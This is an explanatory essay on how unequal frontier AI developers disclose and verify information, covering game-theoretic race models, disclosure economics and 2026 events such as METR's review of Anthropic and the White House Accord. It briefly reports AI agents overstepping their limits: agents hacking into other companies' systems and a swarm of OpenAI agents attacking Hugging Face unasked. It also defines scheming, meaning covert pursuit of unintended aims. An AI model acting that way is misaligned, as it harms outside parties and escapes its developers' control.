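# Voluntary disclosure and verification between unequal AI developers

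## What does it mean for AI developers to disclose and verify?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Each keeps much of its work secret but chooses to show some of it to outsiders. Disclosure means giving another party information that one could have kept secret. A disclosure arrangement is voluntary if no law compels it and any party can leave.

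These companies are not equals, and they take different risks when they disclose. A trailing company may give a richer rival an idea that the rival can use faster, while the leader may show everyone else how to catch up. Much therefore depends on restraint, the stronger side's choice not to use an advantage it has, including one gained from the other's disclosure. Exploitation means using another party's disclosure or restraint for one's own gain, against the purpose for which that party offered it. Weaker parties can exploit stronger ones too, as when a trailing company agrees to a common slowdown and then speeds up while the leader keeps to it.

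### Claims, evidence, verification and commitments

Suppose one AI developer, Alder, is ahead of another, Birch, and tells Birch that it has slowed work on its next model to leave more time for safety testing. This is only a claim, which Alder could easily make even if it were false. Alder then sends a chart of its models' test scores over the past six months, with a curve that flattens toward the end. The chart is evidence, but Alder made it and could have left out its best model. Verification means checking a disclosed claim against evidence that the developer making the claim could not easily have faked. In this case, an outside assessor might read the training records on Alder's own machines and question the engineers one at a time.

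If the assessor confirms Alder's claim, Birch knows what Alder was doing up to the day of the assessment, but not what Alder will do afterward. For assurance about the future, Birch wants a binding commitment, which is a promise that Alder would lose more by breaking than by keeping, such as a contract with a heavy penalty. Developers can easily have verification without commitment, or a signed promise that nobody can check.

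In a case from November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed how fast Anthropic was improving its own. The claim to be checked was a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company then gave METR internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. METR had checked the report using data that Anthropic supplied, but everyone else had only METR's word, so whether a claim counts as verified depends on who has seen the evidence. The review also did not commit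 Anthropic to any particular pace afterwards.

### What a developer can show, and to whom

Capability, meaning what the models can do, is the most obvious thing to disclose. A developer can also disclose pace, or how fast capability is rising. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer can describe its safety practice, meaning the tests it runs and the safeguards it puts around a model, and it can report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, citing Reuters, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. A developer can also announce plans. These are probably the hardest to check, because a plan leaves few traces before a company acts on it and the company may honestly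 change its mind.

Some disclosure is no longer voluntary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal law, lists what California and New York law already requires of frontier developers: a summary of test results, a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which assess the capabilities and risks of particular models. Anthropic wants federal law to also require regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Until it does, publishing risk reports is mostly voluntary, while a developer that publishes a system card may only be doing what the law requires.

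What a developer can safely disclose depends partly on who will see it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that saying exactly what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic had shown METR information that it would not make public, because rivals could then read it too. An evaluator can check a claim without using what it learns to compete. A rival may be best placed to understand the same material, but it also has the strongest motive to copy it.

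When a developer has an incident, its rivals may most need to hear about it, since their own systems may share the flaw, while customers and investors may punish the company for admitting it. Governments also receive voluntary disclosures and, unlike these other groups, can respond by making rules or opening investigations. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinize frontier models before release.

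### Four kinds of inequality

"Ahead" and "behind" described Alder and Birch by capability alone. Companies also differ in computing power and money, which determine how quickly they can act on what they learn, so a leaked training method is worth more to a firm with idle data centers than to one that must first raise funds. Their ability to inspect differs too. A developer with skilled evaluators and enough access can catch a false claim that another would have to take on trust. Finally, some companies can walk away more easily than others because they would lose less if the arrangement ended.

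These inequalities need not all favor the same developer, so calling one "stronger" means little without saying in what respect. For example, Birch might belong to a large and profitable group, while Alder has the better model and is about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Birch could probably also walk away from the arrangement more easily, because Alder has told investors and customers that outsiders check its safety work and would have to explain why the checks had stopped. Anthropic was partly in Alder's position in autumn 2026. It was preparing a public offering, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as the company currently winning the AI race.

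Even rank in capability is partly secret, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, and the best ones may be unreleased. The data that Anthropic gave METR included test scores for unreleased models. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns at the end of September 2026. A company that appears to be second may therefore be first, and Alder and Birch may each have to decide whether to disclose before knowing which of them is ahead.

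### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player's payoff from an outcome is a number for how much that player values it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose Alder and Birch can each cooperate, by keeping to an agreed slower pace, or defect, by racing. In the tables below, Alder's payoff comes first in each pair.

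This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Alder defects** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 12 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If Birch defects, Alder gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Alder does better by defecting whatever Birch does, and the same holds for Birch. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where both cooperate and get 10 each.

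Now lower the reward for racing against a partner who holds back from 12 to 2. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does:

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Alder defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on a possible race between states to build superintelligence. (The paper's own table makes sense as a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first; the table above puts the row player's first.) In one equilibrium both sides cooperate, and in the other both defect. Neither side wants to defect if the other cooperates, so each races only if it fears that the other will.

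Suppose Alder believes that Birch will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 10*p* to Alder on average, and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11%. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one half. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, the less certainty each side needs, so even imperfect verification can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* makes cooperating better.

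The two games also show how verification differs from commitment. A commitment device, as Katzke and Futerman define it, changes the payoffs, for instance through a penalty that makes racing a losing move. Verification makes defection visible without changing the payoffs. That can be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, because a developer that sees its rival cooperating has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, verification doesn't help, because Alder gets its 12 by racing when it learns that Birch is holding back. If the two play repeatedly, verification has some value because Birch can retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race between states is a trust dilemma, but whether the race between companies is one is a separate question.

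The players are equal in both tables. Suppose instead that Alder has more computing power and would get 12 from racing against a patient Birch, while Birch would get only 2 from racing against a patient Alder. Alder then races whatever Birch does. Birch expects this and races too, because racing gets it 1 and being patient gets it 0, even though it never wanted to cheat. Cooperating makes sense for Birch only if something makes Alder give up the extra 2.

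### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for slowing down AI development. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties should confirm that they do, but not that anyone should halt training.

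The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Amodei wanted them to have ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Third, democratic governments would try to do the same with authoritarian ones.

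Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and did so without waiting for anyone else. CNA reported that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware and office space there. The company promised to submit to verification but made no binding commitment about its pace. Its disclosures go to an evaluator, so this step doesn't require Anthropic to show OpenAI anything directly. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together, which he expected to go better with evaluators already in place. He did not intend the voluntary route to replace legislation, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law.

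Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That commitment covers only the first step of the plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. If they did, public model rankings would become an even less reliable guide to which company is ahead.

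Katzke and Futerman count a public statement of this kind as a relatively weak commitment device, since a player who breaks it loses some credibility and perhaps little else. Karpf allowed that Amodei's worry might be genuine, but doubted that the industry should police itself, least of all at the suggestion of the company in the lead. A leader's call for everyone to slow down can be restraint or a way to keep the lead, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

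The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, and did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced most of the text. Each company undertakes to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

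- internal controls that track what models can do and how they behave, both in training and once in use, with an eye to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
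- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

The external auditor's layer is verification in the proper sense, but its findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to show those findings to a rival, the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that this lets companies "define what counts as safety", MercoPress reported. Her objection is hard to answer from the text, because an auditor can confirm that a control works as the company intended without asking whether the company should have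 aimed for more.

The Accord is not legally enforceable and sets no consequences for a breach, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said only this about future legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company may face more legal risk for agreeing with its rivals to slow down than for ignoring the Accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

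## When does a developer gain by revealing what it knows?

The White House Accord lets a company keep its auditor's findings private. But an old argument in economics holds that a company with evidence about its own product will usually publish it even when no law requires it to, because customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Economists call this unraveling. Whether it works depends on who receives the evidence, because customers mostly reward good news, while a rival may use any news against the developer that shares it.

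### Why customers read silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", customers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

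Now suppose that customers judge AI developers by a safety score. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Each wants customers to think its score is as high as possible. If every developer stays silent, customers expect the average, which is 50. A developer with a score of 80 would be underrated by 30 points if it stayed silent, so it publishes, as does everyone else above 50. The remaining silent developers have scores between 0 and 50, so customers lower their guess to 25. Everyone above 25 then publishes, and the guess falls to 12.5. It keeps halving, and the seventh guess is below 1. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Developers don't have to go through these rounds in practice, because anyone who can follow the reasoning can predict the outcome from the start.

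Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. In every equilibrium where the buyer acts on what the salesman says, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. There is also an equilibrium in which the salesman says nothing useful and the buyer ignores whatever he says, but Milgrom set it aside as unnatural because no sensible buyer would ignore precise and provable information.

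In Grossman's model, customers don't need a law that requires disclosure if lying is already illegal. But he limited this result to claims that anyone can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor gives patients nothing they can check, and neither does a developer that simply calls its model safe. For quality that is too hard to prove, Grossman considered warranties against something customers can observe later, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any harm its model causes, and customers would distrust one that offered less than full compensation. This probably works less well for AI, because Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, while the harm a model does also depends on who uses it.

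### What stops the unraveling

Publishing evidence usually costs something, if only because competitors learn from it. Sam McCandlish's defense of the redactions in METR's report, that details would give others a roadmap, describes a cost of this kind. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to the model in 1983. Suppose that the cost is worth 10 points and that every developer below some cut-off *t* stays silent. Customers then value a silent developer at *t*/2, the average of the scores from 0 to *t*. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way. It gets *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent, so

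*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Customers value a silent developer at 10 and a developer that publishes at its score, and publishing costs 10. A developer with a score of 21 publishes because it nets 11, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A developer with a score of 19 would net only 9, so it stays silent.

For a cost of *c*, the cut-off is 2*c*, and nobody publishes once the cost reaches 50. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia also found in later work that the cut-off falls when the evidence is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more.

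Unequal developers may lose different amounts by publishing. Suppose Birch, the trailing developer, loses 30 points because its richer rival can quickly copy what it publishes, while Alder, the leader, loses only 10. Birch stays silent unless its score is above 60, and customers who understand its position value its silence at 30. They value Alder's silence at 10. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of poor safety when it comes from the developer with more to lose by publishing. If Alder's methods are the ones worth copying, Alder loses more by publishing and the numbers are reversed.

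A developer may also have no evidence to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. The cost of helping competitors can't explain this. According to Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, economists take from Dye's paper the explanation that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information.

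Take 200 developers, of which only 100 have run the safety test. Customers know this but can't tell which ones they are, and a developer without a result has no way to prove that it has none. Publishing is free again. The 100 developers without results are silent and have an average score of 50. Of the 100 with results, those below the cut-off *t* are silent too. There are *t* of them, and their average is *t*/2. The average score among all the silent developers is therefore

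(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*).

At the cut-off, a developer gets *t* by publishing and the silent developers' average score by staying silent. Setting the two equal gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, or (*t* + 100)² = 20,000, so *t* is about 41. A developer that tested its model and got 35 therefore stays silent, and others can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test. About 141 of the 200 developers say nothing.

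The cut-off falls to about 24 if customers know that 90% of developers have results, and to 9 if they know that 99% do. A rule requiring developers to publish a list of the tests they have run, but not the scores, could therefore lead them to publish most of the scores as well. Without such a rule, a developer does best to test in private, publish the result if it is good and pretend to have no result if it is bad. If publishing also leaves a developer 10 points worse off, the cut-off with half the developers holding results rises from 41 to about 52.

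Even a complete list may not help readers who can't absorb everything on it. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data from a larger set, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the *k* most favorable. The buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. But they can make this correction only if they know how many items there were, since five good results that would be impressive out of six may not be impressive out of sixty.

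Unraveling also depends on customers rewarding every small improvement. Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to buy a model or allow its release. Suppose that a customer buys only if it expects a score of at least 75. All developers with scores from 50 to 100 can then truthfully say "at least 50". Their average is 75, so the customer buys from any of them. A developer at 60 makes a sale it would have lost by publishing its exact score, and a developer at 90 gains nothing by publishing more because it has already made the sale. This example is adapted from Shishkin, Titova and Zhang's *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2026). Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in their model, so theory alone doesn't settle which will happen. They point out that voluntary disclosure can leave the audience much worse off than mandatory disclosure would. A pass-or-fail audit gives developers the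 same opportunity to hide their exact scores within a group.

All of this assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. If customers always assume a silent developer is a 50, every developer below 50 will stay silent and be overrated.

### When the audience is a rival

Unraveling can happen with customers because every developer wants them to think more highly of it. *Strategic Information Revelation* (1990), by Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura, is about players who can prove what they know to each other before they compete. Full disclosure happens only if silence can be interpreted in a way that every silent player would want to correct. In the apple example, the interpretation is that the box is empty. Between rivals there may be no such interpretation, because strong developers may want to look weak and weak ones strong.

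Suppose Alder knows whether its unreleased model is ahead of Birch's, and can prove it. If Birch thinks Alder is ahead, it buys more chips and hires more researchers to catch up. If Birch thinks Alder is behind, it cuts its prices to drive Alder out of the market. Alder can withstand the price cuts only if its model is in fact better. The numbers below are Alder's payoffs.

| | Birch thinks Alder is ahead | Birch thinks Alder is behind |
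|---|---|---|
| **Alder is ahead** | 6 | 9 |
| **Alder is behind** | 5 | 2 |

If Alder says nothing, Birch assigns some probability *q* to Alder being ahead. If Birch reacts in proportion to *q*, an Alder that is ahead gets 9 − 3*q* by staying silent, which is never less than the 6 it would get by proving its lead. An Alder that is behind gets 2 + 3*q*, which is never less than the 2 it would get by proving that it is behind. As long as Birch is unsure, silence is strictly better for Alder in either position. Birch can't punish silence by assuming the worst, because assuming that a silent Alder is ahead benefits an Alder that is behind, and assuming that it is behind benefits one that is ahead.

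Leaders and laggards both want to protect their methods. A leader also fears that revealing the size of its lead may spur others on, while a laggard fears that if it reveals it is behind, investors and staff may leave and other developers may stop taking it seriously in talks about common standards. Either may have customers and rivals reading the same report. For example, a developer about to sell shares would like investors to believe that it is far ahead and competitors to believe that it isn't, but it can't convince both groups with the same public report.

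*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of the AI race, assumes that a company's internal capabilities stay hidden from others until it deploys them. Until then, others can't tell whether a silent developer has a much better model or nothing new, which is the same problem Dye describes.

Other economists have asked whether competitors would agree to share information before they know what they will learn. *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (Xavier Vives, 1984) and *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Esther Gal-Or, 1985) study firms that are unsure how strong demand will be. Suppose Alder and Birch both rent out computing capacity at no running cost. The price of a unit is *a* minus the total number they offer, where *a* is either 9 or 15 with equal probability. Only Alder finds out which it is.

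If Alder tells Birch nothing, Birch plans for average demand and offers 4 units. Alder's best reply is (*a* − 4)/2 units, which earns it 6.25 when demand is weak and 30.25 when demand is strong, for an average of 18.25. If Alder always shares what it learns, each of them offers *a*/3 units and Alder earns 9 when demand is weak and 25 when it is strong, for an average of 17. Sharing hurts Alder on average because Birch expands when Alder wants to.

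Alder would therefore prefer a policy of secrecy, but it may not be able to keep to one. When demand is weak, Alder earns 9 by proving it and only 6.25 by staying silent, so it will want to disclose. Birch expects this and takes silence to mean that demand is strong. Because of this unraveling, Birch always learns the level of demand, and Alder earns an average of 17, less than it would earn if it could keep to secrecy.

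The conclusion depends on how the firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, sharing news about demand usually benefits a firm, because a rival that hears of strong demand raises its price. Gal-Or showed in 1986 that the results reverse for information about a firm's own costs, which firms gain by sharing when they compete on quantity and by hiding when they compete on price. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) surveyed two decades of such models and found no unifying theory. AI developers compete on price, computing capacity and release dates at once, so applying any one of these results to them would be rash.

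The distinction between facts that a competitor can use and facts that it can't does carry over to AI developers. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses it to explain why managers disclose selectively. A rival can do little with a developer's safety score, but it can use the training method that produced the score, and the evidence that proves the score may reveal that method.

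Models differ on whether disclosure between rivals makes the race itself safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that developers slow down if all of them publish every capability finding at once. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model in which more transparency can at first destroy an equilibrium where both sides stop early.

### When the stronger side would take the whole gain

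Suppose Birch wants to rent a block of computing capacity from Alder, which has no other use for it. The block is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to Birch, but Alder doesn't know how much. Alder names a price, and Birch can only accept or refuse. Without further information, Alder does best to charge 50. If the block is worth 80 to Birch, Birch gains 30 at that price, but if Birch first proves that the value is 80, Alder charges 80 and Birch gains nothing.

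In this case, the worst thing Birch can be taken for is a buyer who would pay 100. Even though such a worst case exists, unraveling fails because Birch never gains by revealing everything. Ali and colleagues study situations like this one, in which the side that receives the information can adjust its offer precisely enough to take everything the other side would have gained from the deal.

Birch may still gain by revealing something. If the block is worth 40 to Birch, it won't buy at a price of 50, and neither side gains. Birch can prove only that the value is below 50, perhaps by showing a budget limit. Alder then does best to charge 25, so Birch gains 15 and Alder earns 25 instead of nothing. Birch's best disclosure is precise enough to get a better offer but too vague to let Alder take the whole gain. Ali and colleagues prove that such games can have equilibria ranging from complete silence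 to full disclosure, and the weaker side does well in some and badly in others.

The paper applies the same reasoning to negotiations without money, where one side proposes a policy and the other can only accept or veto it. For example, Alder could be ahead and propose a joint pause, which it wants to be as long as possible. Birch would like three months and considers six months exactly as bad as no pause. If Birch proves this, Alder proposes six months, and Birch is no better off than if they had never talked. Birch has reason to reveal what it would accept only if it expects Alder to ask for less than the maximum Birch would accept.

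### Why a rival's warning looks like a trick

A developer that discovers a danger in a technique everyone uses has a different problem when it tries to convince others, because they may suspect it of exaggerating to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers this case. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

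The paper has two main results. The first is what it calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it was after conditions have changed). Each laboratory will act only when the risk is very high, because it might lose its place in the race by acting, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in the shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival that receives it is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

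A calculation with made-up numbers shows why "close" matters. Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 situations. Alder's system raises an alarm in 90 of those and, by mistake, in 45 of the other 900. If Birch trusts Alder to pass on exactly what the system finds, the probability that the danger is real after a warning is 90/135, or 67%. Now suppose Birch believes Alder would invent a warning in half of the cases where the system raises no alarm. That adds more than 400 warnings, nearly all false, and the probability drops to 17%. The system's alarms are as reliable as before, but Birch can't tell them from invented warnings.

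If Birch can expose half of the invented warnings, the probability that the danger is real rises only to 26%. If it can expose 90% of them, the probability rises to 51%. Suppose that the safety project would lower Birch's payoff by 20 but prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Birch should then act if the probability is above 20%. If acting alone would lower its payoff by another 30 through lost position, it will wait until the probability is above 50%. An unchecked warning is therefore too weak to justify the project, even if both sides act together. If Birch can expose half of the invented warnings, a warning justifies the project when both sides act together, but not when Birch has to go first. If it can expose 90% of them, Birch will act alone.

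Alder can damage its credibility without inventing anything. If it is sincerely alarmed, it may send Birch the five most disturbing transcripts from its tests and leave out the rest. Milgrom's buyer could correct for this by assuming that the remaining transcripts were less disturbing, but Birch doesn't know how many there were, so it has to consider that Alder may have searched thousands of harmless ones to find these five.

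*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also uses its model to assess how well current warning systems resist this kind of manipulation. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

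A well-equipped leader can check a laggard's warning more easily than the laggard can check the leader's. The leader will probably also encounter new dangers first, so the most important warnings may come from the developer whose evidence the others are least able to check.

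## Does knowing a rival's position make the race safer?

When Alder proves to Birch how good its unreleased model is, Birch may stop trying to catch up, or it may skip safety tests to get ahead. Alder faces the same choice once it sees how close Birch is. Researchers have studied these choices using theoretical models of a race in which developers can trade safety for speed, and recently with an experiment.

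### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race between AI teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster.

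A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point in the race by giving up all its safety, so when µ is large, recklessness rarely changes who wins.

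Suppose Alder and Birch are the only teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety and each wins half the time. If both are completely safe and Alder then cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now faces a 10% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. Alder gains nothing by cutting, so both teams stay completely safe.

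If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(1 + *e*), which is half its capability in this example. A weak team has little to lose by taking risks because it seldom wins, while a strong team expects to win and wants its AI to work. The stronger team always wins in this equilibrium, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak.

Now suppose that both capabilities are public, with Alder at 1.5 and Birch at 1.3. If Alder kept the safety of 0.75 it would choose without knowing about Birch, its score would be 0.75. Birch could beat that with a safety just under 0.55, and would then get about 0.55 instead of 0. Alder therefore has to lower its safety until Birch no longer gains by overtaking, which happens when Alder's safety equals the gap between their capabilities divided by *e*, or 0.2. The probability of disaster rises from 25%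 to 80%. If Birch's capability were 0.3 instead, Alder could be completely safe, and the probability would fall to 0.

The table gives the average probability of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, using the paper's formulas for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
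| **µ = 4, enmity 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **µ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't an option for a developer that constantly tests its own models. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013 by pointing out that researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Disclosure between developers today would move them from the middle column to the right-hand one. At full enmity, disclosure either makes no difference or adds risk. As skill comes to matter more, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy's advantage grows. At lower enmity, Birch gains less by overtaking, so Alder can stay safer when both capabilities are public, and disclosure can reduce the risk.

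With five teams instead of two, the second row becomes 60%, 67% and 67%. Disclosure then hardly changes the danger, most of which comes from the number of competitors.

In an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the model has each team choose its level of safety once and never change it. A real laboratory might invest much more in safety once its leaders believe their work is dangerous, so learning about its own progress could make it more careful. The model also leaves out agreements between teams. Armstrong and colleagues conceded that secrecy can hinder the trust needed to reach them.

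### When the better developer can still lose

In that race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their players are states, and a state that leads by *d* points wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2 points, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

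Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. It also determines whether openness helps. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is safer with public capabilities when *m* is below 6 and with private ones when *m* is above 6. Public information is most dangerous when two rivals find out that they are nearly level. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners no longer decides such a race, and both sides quickly become more careful. States that don't know their rival's capability adjust less. But even in a very decisive race, secrecy may not reduce the risk much. With no luck at all, the formulas behind the table above give a risk of about 49% for these values of µ and enmity, whether capabilities are public or private.

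Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what they had. But even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so knowing that a rival is far behind doesn't always lead the country ahead to slow down.

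Their example of a close race is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite program. The Soviet launch was a public demonstration that nobody could dispute, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they can't test the model, because they are few and the authors chose them to fit it.

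Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required, and they spent heavily and kept their work secret. This suggests that developers should share their positions early, while nobody knows which approach will work, and be more careful about sharing them near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one. Most new frontier models do, which suggests that the AI race is now fairly decisive, although a laggard could still find a better method.

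A laggard's behavior also depends on whether it still has a chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race in which states keep learning and can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. If Birch is so far behind that it could win only by being reckless, proving the size of the gap to Birch may be the worst thing Alder can do.

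A trailing AI developer can also cause a disaster by running a dangerous system, but the results so far assume that only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's safety counts too, and found that both sides become less careful. Each side bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it is already at the maximum.

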